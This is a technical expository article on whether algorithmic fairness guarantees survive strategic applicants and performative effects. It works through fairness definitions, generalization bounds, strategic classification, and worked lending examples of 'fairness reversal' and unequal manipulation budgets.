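# Fairness guarantees under strategic users and adaptive AI

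## What a fairness guarantee promises and what it assumes

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people alike, and of how to build decision rules that do. The rule is usually a classifier, which takes a description of a person, such as their income or payment history, and returns yes or no. Lenders use classifiers to grant credit, employers use them to screen applications, and courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Researchers have defined equal treatment mathematically in several ways, and have developed training methods that produce classifiers that provably meet these definitions up to a small error.

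Most of these proofs yield a static guarantee, which is a proven property of a model that holds for data from one fixed distribution. The distribution describes how common each combination of features, group and outcome is in a population. But people can change their features in response to a model. An applicant who learns that the bank counts open credit lines can close a few. Most analysis of fair algorithms nonetheless treats people as immutable lists of features, as Estornell, Das and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unfairness Despite Awareness*. Whether a guarantee still holds after people respond depends on exactly what the theorem covers.

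### Four definitions

Suppose each loan applicant has features $X$, belongs to a group $A$ (0 or 1, for simplicity) and has an outcome $Y$, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 otherwise. The lender computes a score $R$ from the features and accepts everyone who scores at least $t$ ($\hat Y = 1$).

Demographic parity requires the lender to accept both groups at the same rate:

$$\Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0] = \Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1].$$

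US employment guidelines contain a looser version, the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by picking good borrowers in one group and unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect predictor. If 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 30 of 100 in the other, a lender who foresaw every outcome and accepted exactly those 90 people would violate it.

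Their alternative compares like with like. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group:

$$\Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = 1] = \Pr[\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = 1].$$

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default, so the equation must hold for both $Y = 0$ and $Y = 1$. The perfect predictor satisfies both requirements.

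Calibration concerns the score itself. If the lender expresses $R$ as a probability of repayment, calibration within groups means that among applicants with a score of $p$, a share $p$ repay, in each group:

$$\Pr[Y = 1 \mid R = p, A = a] = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and } a.$$

Multicalibration requires calibration for every group in a large specified collection. A lender cannot in general satisfy every fairness criterion at once. Hardt, Price and Srebro cite a result of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that a score calibrated within each group does not in general satisfy a criterion equivalent to equalized odds.

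The choice of fairness criterion also affects profit. Hardt, Price and Srebro analyzed 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, counting anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months as a defaulter. Their hypothetical lender makes money on borrowers whose chance of avoiding default is above 82%. A single threshold for all races kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds is expensive because the lender must classify everyone as poorly as the group whose scores predict default least well.

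### Proving the guarantee

A lender can meet a fairness definition by keeping the trained score and changing the threshold for each group. Each threshold accepts some share of a group's defaulters and some share of its repayers. As the threshold falls, this pair of shares traces the group's ROC curve from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For equal opportunity, the lender picks a target, say accepting 80% of repayers, and uses the threshold that achieves it in each group. Equalized odds is harder because both shares must match across groups, and the groups' curves may not cross at a useful point. Hardt, Price and Srebro solve this by randomizing some decisions. The lender picks a point that lies under both curves and reaches it in each group with two thresholds, accepting everyone above the upper one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and accepting those in between with a set probability.

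This method needs to know each applicant's group at the moment of decision, which the law often forbids. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build the constraint into training instead, so that the finished classifier can do without the group label. They look for the classifier with the fewest errors among those whose fairness gaps are small, and they allow $Q$, a random mixture of classifiers. The constrained problem becomes a game over the quantity

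$$L(Q, \lambda) = \widehat{\mathrm{err}}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k \,\big(\hat\gamma_k(Q) - \hat c_k\big),$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}$ is the error rate in the training data, $\hat\gamma_k(Q)$ is the measured disparity in constraint $k$, $\hat c_k$ is the disparity allowed, and $\lambda_k \ge 0$ is the price of exceeding it. One player raises the price on whichever constraints the current mixture violates. The other responds with the classifier that minimises errors plus penalties. That second step is ordinary classification with adjusted weights: if the lender accepts one group too often, each further acceptance from that group costs more. The average of the two players' moves approaches an equilibrium, and the classifier there has the lowest training error that the constraints permit. For demographic parity the procedure stops within $16B^2\log(2|\mathcal A|+1)/\nu^2$ rounds, where $|\mathcal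 A|$ is the number of groups, $B$ caps the total price and $\nu$ is the tolerated distance from equilibrium.

The method handles demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not calibration. Each constraint must apply to a set of people that the analyst can define before choosing the classifier, such as "repayers in group 1". Calibration doesn't meet this requirement because the classifier determines which people have a score of $p$.

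So far the lender has equal rates in a data set. A sampling bound carries them over to the population. For a rule that the lender fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality is enough. In the form that *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses, a rate measured on $N$ independent cases lies within $\epsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

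$$N \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

A lender needs 4,612 applicants from a group to estimate that group's acceptance rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. With that many applicants from each of two groups, the lender can estimate the gap between their acceptance rates to within four points with 90% confidence.

A trained classifier needs more than this, because the training method picked it partly for looking fair on this very sample. The bound then has to hold for every classifier the method might have picked. Agarwal and colleagues obtain one from the Rademacher complexity of the class, a measure of how well its members can fit pure noise. For most common classes it gives

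$$\big|\,\mathbb E[h(X) \mid A = a] - \mathbb E[h(X)]\,\big| \le \tilde O\big(n_a^{-1/2}\big) \quad \text{for every group } a,$$

where $h(X)$ is the classifier's decision, $n_a$ is the number of training examples from group $a$, and the $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. A group with a hundredth as many examples gets a bound ten times as loose. For equalized odds the relevant count is smaller still, since it covers only the repayers, or only the defaulters, within one group. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) arrives at similar conditions by a different route: the classifier must not depend too closely on the particular sample, and no group's share of the population may shrink towards zero.

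Put together, a static guarantee has this form:

$$\text{for every } \mathcal D: \quad \Pr_{S \sim \mathcal D^n}\big[\,\Delta(h_S; \mathcal D) \le \epsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $S$ is a sample of $n$ people from the population $\mathcal D$, $h_S$ is the classifier trained on $S$, and $\Delta(h; \mathcal D)$ is the fairness gap of $h$ in that population. Recent theorems use the same set-up. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026), for instance, gives bounds for demographic parity and equalized odds using a sample from one unknown distribution.

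The guarantee holds for every $\mathcal D$, so the lender doesn't need to know the population in advance. But the sample is drawn from $\mathcal D$, the classifier is trained on that sample, and the gap is then measured on the same $\mathcal D$. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the population changes in between. Agarwal and colleagues include this restriction in their definition of demographic parity, which a classifier satisfies "under a distribution". Their experiments share it too. They split each of four data sets at random, with three quarters for training and one quarter for testing, and found that almost all the methods they compared reduced disparities substantially with little loss of accuracy. A random split makes the test population the same as the training population, so experiments of this kind cannot show what happens when people respond to the classifier.

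### Two models of a population that reacts

The older of the two models is a Stackelberg game between a decision-maker, who moves first, and an applicant, who responds. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) motivates it with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, so an admissions office might use it, and parents who know this can buy books that no one reads. In the model, the decision-maker first publishes a classifier $f$. Then a person with features $x$, who knows $f$, may change them to $x'$ at a cost $c(x, x')$. The decision-maker wants the outcome to match the person's original qualification, and so should choose $f$ with this response in mind.

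With decisions coded as 0 and 1, Estornell and colleagues write the applicant's utility as

$$u(x, x') = f(x') - f(x) - c(x, x').$$

The best response is the $x'$ that maximizes this. Since $f(x)$ is the same whatever the applicant does, the applicant only has to weigh acceptance against cost. Someone whom $f$ already accepts changes nothing. Someone whom it rejects finds the lowest-cost features that $f$ would accept and adopts them if the cost is below 1 (the value of acceptance), and otherwise does nothing. Many papers replace this comparison with a manipulation budget $B$, the highest cost that a person can or will bear.

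Suppose the lender from the earlier example sets a threshold of 620 and applicants can raise their scores directly. Raising a score by 50 points costs exactly as much as the loan is worth, so everyone less than 50 points short moves up to 620. Each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 initially score 620 or more, so the rule satisfies demographic parity exactly. If 150 people in the first group and 50 in the second start less than 50 points below the threshold, the acceptance rates rise from 30% to 45% and 35%. Both groups face the same rule and the same costs, but their rates differ because demographic parity does not limit how many people in each group start just below the threshold.

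The model assumes that applicants know the rule. Keeping the rule secret is a weak defence, since outsiders can infer a good deal about it from the decisions. As Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) note in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, secrecy also creates a fairness problem because it favours insiders who know how the system works. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that when applicants must guess at a hidden classifier, small errors in their guesses can cause large errors for a decision-maker who assumed they would guess correctly.

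The second model drops the story about motives. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from the observation that a deployed model can change the data it will meet, for whatever reason. They describe the effect with a distribution map $\mathcal D(\cdot)$: if the lender deploys the model with parameters $\theta$, the population that results is $\mathcal D(\theta)$. Ordinary training minimises the average loss $\ell$ over a fixed $\mathcal D$. The quantity that matters after deployment is the performative risk,

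$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb E_{Z \sim \mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z; \theta),$$

in which $\theta$ appears twice, once in the model and once in the population on which the lender judges it.

Strategic classification is the special case in which the map comes from best responses. To draw one person from $\mathcal D(\theta)$, draw features and a true outcome $(x, y)$ from the original population, replace $x$ with that person's best response to the model, and keep $y$ (and, for a fairness question, the group label). Perdomo and colleagues used this recipe in a credit simulation. Their model predicts default, so applicants want a low score. The benefit is linear in the features and the cost is quadratic, so the best response shifts every changeable feature from $x$ to $x - \varepsilon\theta$, where a larger $\varepsilon$ means that features are easier to change. Everyone moves a little, whereas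 under the lender's sharp threshold only the people just below it move. How people respond depends heavily on the assumed benefit and cost.

The inclusion holds in only one direction. A bank that judges an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The outcome $y$ then changes even though the applicant has manipulated nothing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), adds the case of school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then help them in order to change that outcome. The survey also points out a limit of the map. In its basic form it has no memory, so the same model always produces the same population, regardless of which models came before it.

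The static guarantee bounds $\Delta(h_\theta; \mathcal D)$, but the people who apply after deployment experience $\Delta(h_\theta; \mathcal D(\theta))$. A lender could measure the second quantity by waiting for applicants to respond to the rule and then drawing a fresh sample. Hoeffding's inequality would apply to that sample as long as the rule stayed the same. But if the lender found a gap and corrected the rule, the population would change again and the measurement would be out of date.

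### Gaming and improvement

Both the attic of books and the credit simulation keep $y$ fixed when $x$ changes, which is often a poor assumption about what people do. An applicant who pays down debts to raise a credit score may become a safer borrower. Kleinberg and Raghavan criticise earlier work for treating all strategic effort as undesirable. In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or look up the homework answers, and the teacher sees only the test and homework marks. The weight the teacher gives each mark affects which of these the student does.

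Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the distinction a formal basis. Gaming changes the prediction and leaves the true outcome alone; improvement changes both. For a whole population they compare the average outcome after people have responded to $f$ with the average before:

$$I(f) = \mathbb E[\,Y \text{ after the response to } f\,] - \mathbb E[Y].$$

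Miller and colleagues say that a classifier encourages improvement on average if $I(f)$ is positive, and otherwise class it as encouraging gaming. Telling which it does requires knowing cause and effect, not just correlations in the data. In their example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. This rule improves applicants if contributing makes people better engineers, but not if good engineers merely happen to contribute more. A rule that looks only at a symptom of skill can still encourage improvement, provided that acquiring the skill and the symptom together is easier than faking the symptom, so checking whether a classifier uses causal features is not enough. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is in general as hard as discovering the causal structure.

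People may also mix manipulation and improvement. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), applicants choose between an easy manipulation that may fail and a harder improvement that is certain to work, and those close to the threshold choose manipulation. People close to the threshold were also the ones whose movement opened the gap in the lender's acceptance rates.

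Fairness definitions differ in whether they distinguish gaming from improvement. Demographic parity does not depend on $Y$, so it is the same whether applicants gamed the rule or became better borrowers. Equal opportunity depends on the acceptance rate among qualified applicants. Gaming changes only how many of them the lender accepts, while improvement also adds people to the qualified group and so changes the rate's denominator. Gaming affects calibration most directly. If people who started at 580 or 600 now all show 620, applicants at 620 repay less often than that score used to imply, and the score becomes inaccurate at the lender's cutoff. If the same people had improved enough to deserve a 620, the score would have stayed calibrated.

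### Who may adapt

Applicants are the best-studied case, and they change the population in which the theorem's gap is measured. The model can also change. When a lender retrains on last year's borrowers, the new sample comes from a population that last year's rule helped shape, and the new rule changes that population again. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which this sequence converges to a performatively stable model, one that is the best for the population it produces.

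An auditor who tests a system on a sample of cases learns its acceptance rates during the test. Hoeffding's inequality lets the auditor generalize from those rates to the cases that were not sampled, but not to a system that behaves differently after the test, even if the population stays the same.

The last group is the people who supply the data. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention work on regression in which participants don't change their features but choose which outcome to report. The designer looks for a strategyproof procedure, one where nobody gains by misreporting. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models towards what people say they prefer, depends on reports of this kind. A rater who wants to steer the model may misreport their preferences, and then the sample $S$ is no longer drawn from the distribution that the theorem is about.

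## How a fair classifier can become the less fair one

The lender's 620 threshold satisfied demographic parity only until applicants responded to it. When applicants respond, a classifier trained to be fair can even end up with a larger gap between groups than one trained only for accuracy. Estornell, Das and colleagues (2023) call this a fairness reversal in *Group-Fair Classification with Strategic Agents*. An earlier version, the 2021 preprint *Unfairness Despite Awareness*, has somewhat different theorems and data.

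They compare two classifiers for the same population. The conventional classifier $f_C$ maximizes accuracy. The fair classifier $f_F$ trades accuracy against a fairness gap $U$:

$$f_F = \arg\max_f \; (1-\alpha)\Pr[f(X)=Y] - \alpha\, U(f).$$

$U(f)$ is the gap between the groups' acceptance rates, measured among everyone, among qualified people, or among unqualified people. The weight on fairness, $\alpha$, lies between 0 and 1. For these gaps, choosing $\alpha$ is equivalent to capping the gap at some value and maximizing accuracy under that cap.

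A manipulation budget $B$ leads to a fairness reversal if $f_F$ has a smaller gap than $f_C$ before anyone responds, but a gap at least as large once everyone has played their best response. With an unlimited budget, both classifiers accept everyone and both gaps are zero. This tie would count as a reversal under the definition, so Estornell and colleagues exclude such budgets.

### Manipulation as a lower threshold

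Take a single score $x$ between 0 and 1, and a rule that accepts everyone at $\theta$ or above. Only rejected people have a reason to change their score, and they raise it exactly to $\theta$. If the cost grows with the distance and someone at 0.55 can afford to reach $\theta$, then so can everyone between 0.55 and $\theta$. The rule therefore ends up accepting everyone whose true score is at least

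$$\theta^{(B)} = \min\{x : c(x,\theta) \le B\}.$$

Estornell and colleagues state in a lemma in the preprint that a threshold of $\theta$ on manipulated scores makes the same decisions as the lower threshold $\theta^{(B)}$ on true scores. Applicants respond differently to each classifier, so each is applied to a different population after deployment. The lemma lets us compare both on the original population, where a single curve $U(\theta)$ gives the gap at every threshold. Manipulation moves both thresholds to the left along that curve.

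Suppose two groups of equal size have scores with density $2x$ in group 1 and $2(1-x)$ in group 0, so group 1 tends to score higher. A threshold $t$ accepts a share $1-t^2$ of group 1 and $(1-t)^2$ of group 0. The gap is

$$U(t) = (1-t^2) - (1-t)^2 = 2t(1-t).$$

The gap is zero when the lender accepts everyone or no one, and it peaks at 0.50 when $t = 0.5$. Suppose also that an applicant with score $x$ repays with probability $x - 0.1$ (and never repays if $x$ is below 0.1). The lender makes the fewest errors by accepting people who are more likely to repay than to default, which means a threshold of 0.6. That threshold accepts 64% of group 1 and 16% of group 0, so the gap is 0.48.

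Now a regulator caps the gap at 0.32. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 both meet the cap exactly, but 0.2 misclassifies 40.5% of applicants and 0.8 only 28.5%, so the lender chooses 0.8. Acceptance falls to 36% in group 1 and 4% in group 0. The lender has narrowed the gap only by rejecting more applicants, including three quarters of the group 0 applicants it used to accept.

Applicants then learn the rule, and everyone can raise their score by the same amount. The table gives the effective threshold, the gap and the share of applicants misclassified under each rule, assuming that misreporting a score does not change whether a person repays.

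| Affordable increase | Conventional: threshold | Gap | Error | Fair: threshold | Gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 24.5% | 0.8 | 0.32 | 28.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 25.5% | 0.7 | 0.42 | 25.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 28.5% | 0.6 | 0.48 | 24.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 33.5% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 25.5% |

When users can manage an increase of 0.1, the fair rule's gap already exceeds its cap of 0.32 but is still smaller than the conventional rule's. The gaps are equal at 0.2, and at 0.3 the fair rule has the larger one. It now accepts 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0, while the conventional rule accepts 91% and 49%. The fair rule's gap stays larger until users can manage an increase of 0.8, when both rules accept everyone.

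The cause is the people with scores between 0.6 and 0.8, whom the lender rejected to meet the cap. Seventy percent of them belong to group 1, so rejecting them narrowed the gap. They are also the rejected applicants closest to the new threshold, so they are the first to get back in. Under the conventional rule, a score increase of 0.3 lets in people with true scores between 0.3 and 0.6, 55% of whom belong to group 0.

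### When reversal occurs

In the example, the gap rises to a single peak and then falls. Estornell and colleagues derive this shape from a single-crossing condition on the data. For acceptance rates, the condition is that group 1's share of the people with score $x$ is below its share of the whole population up to some score, and above it from there on. As the threshold rises past a score, each group's acceptance rate falls in proportion to the group's density at that score. The gap therefore widens where group 0 is denser, narrows where group 1 is denser, and peaks at the crossing. In the example, a fraction $x$ of the people with score $x$ belong to group 1, and the crossing is at 0.5.

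For the gap among qualified people, the comparison is with group 1's share of the qualified, and for the gap among unqualified people, it is with group 1's share of the unqualified. Both cases also assume that group and outcome are independent given the score. In lending, this means two applicants with the same score must be equally likely to repay, whatever their group. A score calibrated within each group has this property, but many real scores don't.

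A second single-crossing condition gives the error curve one lowest point, where $\Pr[Y=1 \mid x]$ passes 1/2. The preprint's lemma incorrectly places this point where $\Pr[Y=1 \mid x]$ equals the overall rate of positive outcomes, although its proof correctly derives 1/2. In the example, the overall repayment rate is 40.5%, so the lemma as stated would put the "accurate" threshold at about 0.5 instead of 0.6. The corresponding theorem in the published version assumes a single lowest point directly, so the mistake does not affect it.

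The preprint proves that, under these conditions, $f_F$ becomes less fair than $f_C$ for some range of budgets if and only if $f_F$ has the higher threshold, $\theta_F > \theta_C$. The gap peaks at the threshold $\theta_U$.

- Suppose $\theta_F > \theta_C$. The fair threshold must lie to the right of the peak, because otherwise it would have had the larger gap from the start. As budgets grow, both effective thresholds slide left and the conventional one stays ahead. By the time the fair threshold reaches $\theta_U$, the conventional one is already some way down the other side, with a smaller gap.
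- Suppose $\theta_F < \theta_C$. Now the fair threshold must lie to the left of the peak, so its gap only shrinks as budgets grow. The conventional threshold trails behind it and never has the smaller gap.

The threshold of 0.2 that the lender did not choose is an example of the second case. An increase of 0.1 would lower the effective threshold to 0.1 and bring its gap to 0.18, while the conventional gap rose to 0.50.

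Estornell and colleagues call a classifier selective if it reaches fairness by rejecting more people, and inclusive if it does so by accepting more. Later work sometimes drops this distinction. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a lemma in which a classifier trained to be fair has the larger gap after manipulation, with no condition on its threshold. The threshold of 0.2 is a counterexample to this lemma.

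The published paper also shows that a higher threshold for the fair rule is enough for reversal, even if the gap has several peaks. The gap disappears once a rule accepts everyone, and the conventional rule does so at a smaller budget because its threshold is lower. In the example, with an increase of 0.7, the conventional rule accepts everyone, while the fair rule still has a gap of 0.18. This argument makes the theorem very general but limits what a lender can learn from it, because the budget that produces the reversal may be so large that almost everyone is accepted, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that real applicants have such a budget.

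### Why the fair threshold ends up higher

The preprint gives a sufficient condition for fairness training to raise the threshold. If the gap peaks below the accurate threshold ($\theta_U < \theta_C$), then $\theta_F > \theta_C$ for some range of fairness weights $\alpha$. The condition means that the advantaged group is over-represented among the people whom the conventional rule only just accepts.

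The error curve is flat at its lowest point, so moving the threshold slightly in either direction barely reduces accuracy. If the gap peaks below the most accurate threshold, a small move up reduces the gap, while a move down increases it until the threshold has passed the peak. In the example, the peak is at 0.5 and the most accurate threshold is 0.6, and a weight of $\alpha = 0.25$ moves the threshold to exactly 0.8. If the most accurate threshold had been 0.4, a small correction would have moved it down, and there would have been no reversal.

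In the published version, Estornell and colleagues also prove that, for acceptance rates, $f_F$ is more selective than $f_C$ if and only if the weight $\alpha$ satisfies $0 < \alpha \le \alpha^*$, where $\alpha^*$ depends on the population. Above $\alpha^*$, fairness counts for so much that the classifier starts accepting people who will probably default, because they have features that are more common in the disadvantaged group. For some populations $\alpha^*$ is zero or negative, so $f_F$ is never more selective. Where $\alpha^*$ is positive, the danger lies at moderate weights, which a designer would pick to improve fairness without giving up much accuracy.

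### The gain in accuracy

In the table, the fair rule at first becomes more accurate as applicants manipulate it. Misreporting effectively lowers the threshold. It only turns rejections into acceptances, so any new errors are acceptances of people who will default. The conventional threshold is already at its most accurate point, so lowering it makes the rule less accurate. The fair rule's threshold is stricter and can fall to that point before it becomes too lenient. At an increase of 0.2, the fair rule in the example makes exactly the decisions that the conventional rule was designed to make.

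The preprint proves this accuracy reversal for the special case where one threshold perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people. In that case, the fair classifier is more accurate if the share of people who can manipulate their way past $\theta_C$ and the share who can manipulate their way past $\theta_F$ add up to at least the share between the two thresholds. The published theorem does not require perfect separation. It shows that whenever $\theta_F > \theta_C$, there is some budget at which $f_F$ is the more accurate classifier.

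The accuracy reversal and the fairness reversal can begin at different budgets. In the example, accuracy reverses just above 0.1 and fairness just above 0.2. For budgets between those values, the fair rule is both fairer and more accurate than the conventional one, so manipulation has helped it. Above 0.2, the fair rule is still more accurate but is now less fair than the conventional one.

### Several features

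The theorems are weaker for classifiers that use several features, as most do. When a classifier uses only one score, raising the threshold leaves a subset of the people it accepted before. But when there are several features, training for fairness may tilt the boundary as well as shift it, so that the fair classifier and the conventional one each accept some people whom the other rejects.

The preprint has three results for this case. For any family of classifiers that includes all linear ones, some population and some cost function produce a reversal. For any given pair of classifiers, some cost function makes the gap of $f_F$ exceed that of $f_C$ by more than

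$$U(f_C) - \Pr[\,f_F \text{ accepts and } f_C \text{ rejects}\,],$$

where $U(f_C)$ is the conventional gap before anyone responds. The bound is largest when $f_F$ accepts no one new, but the cost function that achieves it may be contrived. The last result uses a natural cost, the straight-line distance between the old and new features, and covers linear classifiers. It requires each feature to push group membership and outcome in the same direction, and the two classifiers to give each feature weights of the same sign. Of nine linear models that Estornell and colleagues trained, five approximately met the condition on signs.

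The published version has a simpler condition. If $f_C$ also accepts everyone whom $f_F$ accepts, then some budget leads to a reversal. The theorem holds for distance-based costs and for costs that depend on how much a change improves a person's apparent chance of a good outcome, such as the risk of an audit when auditors look hardest at the most promising applications. With the second kind of cost, rejected people adopt the least impressive features that still get them accepted. The problem then reduces to a threshold on $\Pr[Y=1 \mid x]$, and the argument for a single score applies again. Most of the classifiers in the experiments satisfied the subset condition only approximately.

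### Experiments

In their preprint, Estornell and colleagues used three data sets, with race as the group in each. The classifiers predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend, whether a law student would pass the bar exam, or whether a community had a high crime rate. They first trained thresholds on single features, using four features from each data set and three fairness gaps. The fair threshold was higher than the accurate one in 30 of the 36 combinations. In the other six, the gap was negligible at every threshold, the fair classifier accepted everyone, or the accurate threshold lay below the peak of the gap.

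They then combined the features, using logistic regression, support vector machines and neural networks as conventional classifiers. They trained the fair classifiers with the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues and with GerryFair, which aims at fairness across many subgroups at once. A gradient-based search approximated each person's best response. On the law school and crime data, fairness reversal was common for every combination of fairness gap, conventional classifier and training method. Accuracy also reversed in every case where fairness did.

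The results were different for the recidivism data. The fair threshold was usually higher when the classifier used one feature, but reversal was rare when it used all of them. Estornell and colleagues describe reversal as infrequent in the main text and as non-existent in the supplement. They note that group and outcome are less closely correlated in this data set than in the other two, so the features that predict reoffending reveal less about race. They suspect that the people who gain from manipulation are therefore more representative of the whole population, so accepting them widens the gap less. This explanation fits the theory, but they did not test it separately.

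The published paper leaves out the recidivism data and adds data sets on income, student grades and credit. It also adds gradient-boosted trees and a third fairness method, which adjusts a trained classifier's predictions using each person's group. Reversals were again common but not universal, and they were larger with this third method. In those tests people could also lie about their group, and the gap changed abruptly once the budget was large enough to allow this lie.

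The acceptance rates in three examples with two features each show the difference between selective and inclusive classifiers:

| Data | Advantaged group, conventional → fair | Disadvantaged group, conventional → fair | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (men, women) | 63% → 42% | 45% → 39% | 18 → 3 |
| Crime (white, non-white) | 84% → 62% | 26% → 23% | 58 → 39 |
| Law school (white, non-white) | 64% → 62% | 35% → 51% | 29 → 11 |

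On the income data, the fair classifier accepted fewer men and fewer women than the conventional classifier, and manipulation led to a reversal. On the law school data, it mostly accepted more non-white students and stayed fairer over a wide range of budgets, but in the preprint reversals were common on this data too. A designer therefore can't tell from the data set alone whether a reversal will happen, and has to compare the acceptance rates of the particular classifiers.

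These experiments used data from real people but simulated their responses to the classifier, assuming that everyone knows the rule and calculates the best response to it. In the crime data, the "applicants" are whole communities. The experiments therefore show that the conditions for reversal are common in standard data sets, but they don't show how often reversal happens in practice.

Whether the gaps reverse depends heavily on how many applicants know the rule and respond to it. Suppose that in the lending example only a share $q$ of each group responds, and each of them can raise their score by $b$. For $b$ up to 0.6, the gaps reverse only if $q \times b$ is greater than 0.2. If $b$ is 0.3, more than two thirds of applicants would have to respond.

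Lv and colleagues ran simulations on credit, income and diabetes data, with gender as the group, mainly to see whether hiding the fairness constraint from applicants helps. Over as many as 40 rounds of interaction, the gap in acceptance rates rose sharply both when applicants knew the constraint and when there was no constraint, so a widening gap is not by itself evidence of a reversal.

### Relaxing the assumptions

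In the lending example, everyone can raise their score by the same amount. The gaps reverse even though the advantaged group has no extra money or skill. Unequal budgets would give each group its own effective threshold, and the comparison along a single curve would no longer work.

The model also assumes that applicants raise their scores only by misreporting. If they raised them by becoming better borrowers instead, the reversal in acceptance rates would remain, but the error rates and the gaps among qualified and unqualified people would change.

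In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people who choose whether to comply with a rule, and so choose their own true outcome. A designer first randomizes some decisions to equalize error rates across groups, much as Hardt, Price and Srebro did. The designer then adjusts the reward or penalty attached to each decision until both groups comply at the same rate. The resulting classifier satisfies equalized odds, and a positive decision is equally reliable for both groups. With fixed behavior, those two properties are generally incompatible when the groups have different rates of compliance. However, the same decision may carry a larger fine or a smaller benefit for one group than for the other. People's responses make the fairness criteria achievable in this model, whereas in a model of pure misreporting they can only change the information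 the classifier uses.

Estornell and colleagues assume a designer who trains on honest data and does not expect anyone to respond to the classifier. A lender who knows that everyone can add 0.1 to their score could instead publish a threshold of 0.9. The effective threshold would then be 0.8 and the gap 0.32, as the regulator requires. But people with true scores between 0.8 and 0.9 would have to inflate them to get a loan they could have received honestly under a published threshold of 0.8. The lender also has to know how much applicants can add. If they can add 0.2, the effective threshold falls to 0.7 and the gap is 0.42.

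Several researchers have built this foresight into the choice of classifier. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) sets up a game in which the learner accounts for manipulation while pursuing a fairness goal. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* adds the possibility of real improvement. In its simulations using credit score statistics, a firm that ignored people's responses could equalize decision rates and still weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. A firm that anticipated the responses met the same fairness criteria while preserving or strengthening that incentive. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, who built the model, therefore describe anticipation as a third way to reach fairness, alongside accepting more of the disadvantaged group and rejecting more of the advantaged one.

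Even a lender that knows the budget exactly can't always compensate by raising its threshold. If everyone can add 0.3, the strictest threshold that still accepts anyone is 1, the top of the scale. That gives an effective threshold of 0.7 and a gap of 0.42, well above the cap. To bring the gap down to 0.32 without rejecting everyone, the lender would have to publish a threshold of 0.5, which would accept everyone with a true score of at least 0.2.

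## Unequal means to respond, and classifiers built to allow for them

In the reversal example, everyone could raise their score by the same amount. When one group can raise its scores more than another, parity fails even if the groups are otherwise identical. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have true scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person is qualified if their true score is at least 0.7, so a threshold of 0.7 accepts exactly the qualified 30% of each group. People in group A can raise their scores by up to 0.2, and people in group B by only 0.05. Once they respond, the lender accepts everyone in group A with a true score of at least 0.5 and everyone in group B with at least 0.65, so the acceptance rates become 50% and 35%.

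The rule still gives the same decision to people with equal observed scores, so it formally satisfies individual fairness, the requirement that similar people receive similar decisions. But someone in group A with a true score of 0.6 gets the loan, while someone in group B with the same true score does not.

The lender could publish a threshold of 0.9 to offset group A's budget. In group A, all qualified members and no others could then reach it. In group B, only people with true scores of at least 0.85 could, so the lender would accept 15% of the group and reject half of its qualified members. The gap in acceptance rates would still be 15 points, as it is for every threshold from 0.2 to 1 when scores are evenly spread.

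### Errors that favor one group

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this pattern is general. In its model, moving from score $x$ to $y$ costs a member of group $m$ $c_m(y)-c_m(x)$, and the same move costs members of group B at least as much as members of group A. The cost can include time as well as money, as with preparation courses for the SAT, the US college admissions test, and the same price is a greater burden on a poorer family. Acceptance is worth 1 to everyone. Each group has its own true cutoff $\tau_m$, and group B's may be lower because a disadvantaged group's scores can understate its members' ability.

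The threshold that classifies group $m$ perfectly is the highest score that someone exactly at the cutoff can afford to reach:

$$\sigma_m = c_m^{-1}\big(c_m(\tau_m)+1\big).$$

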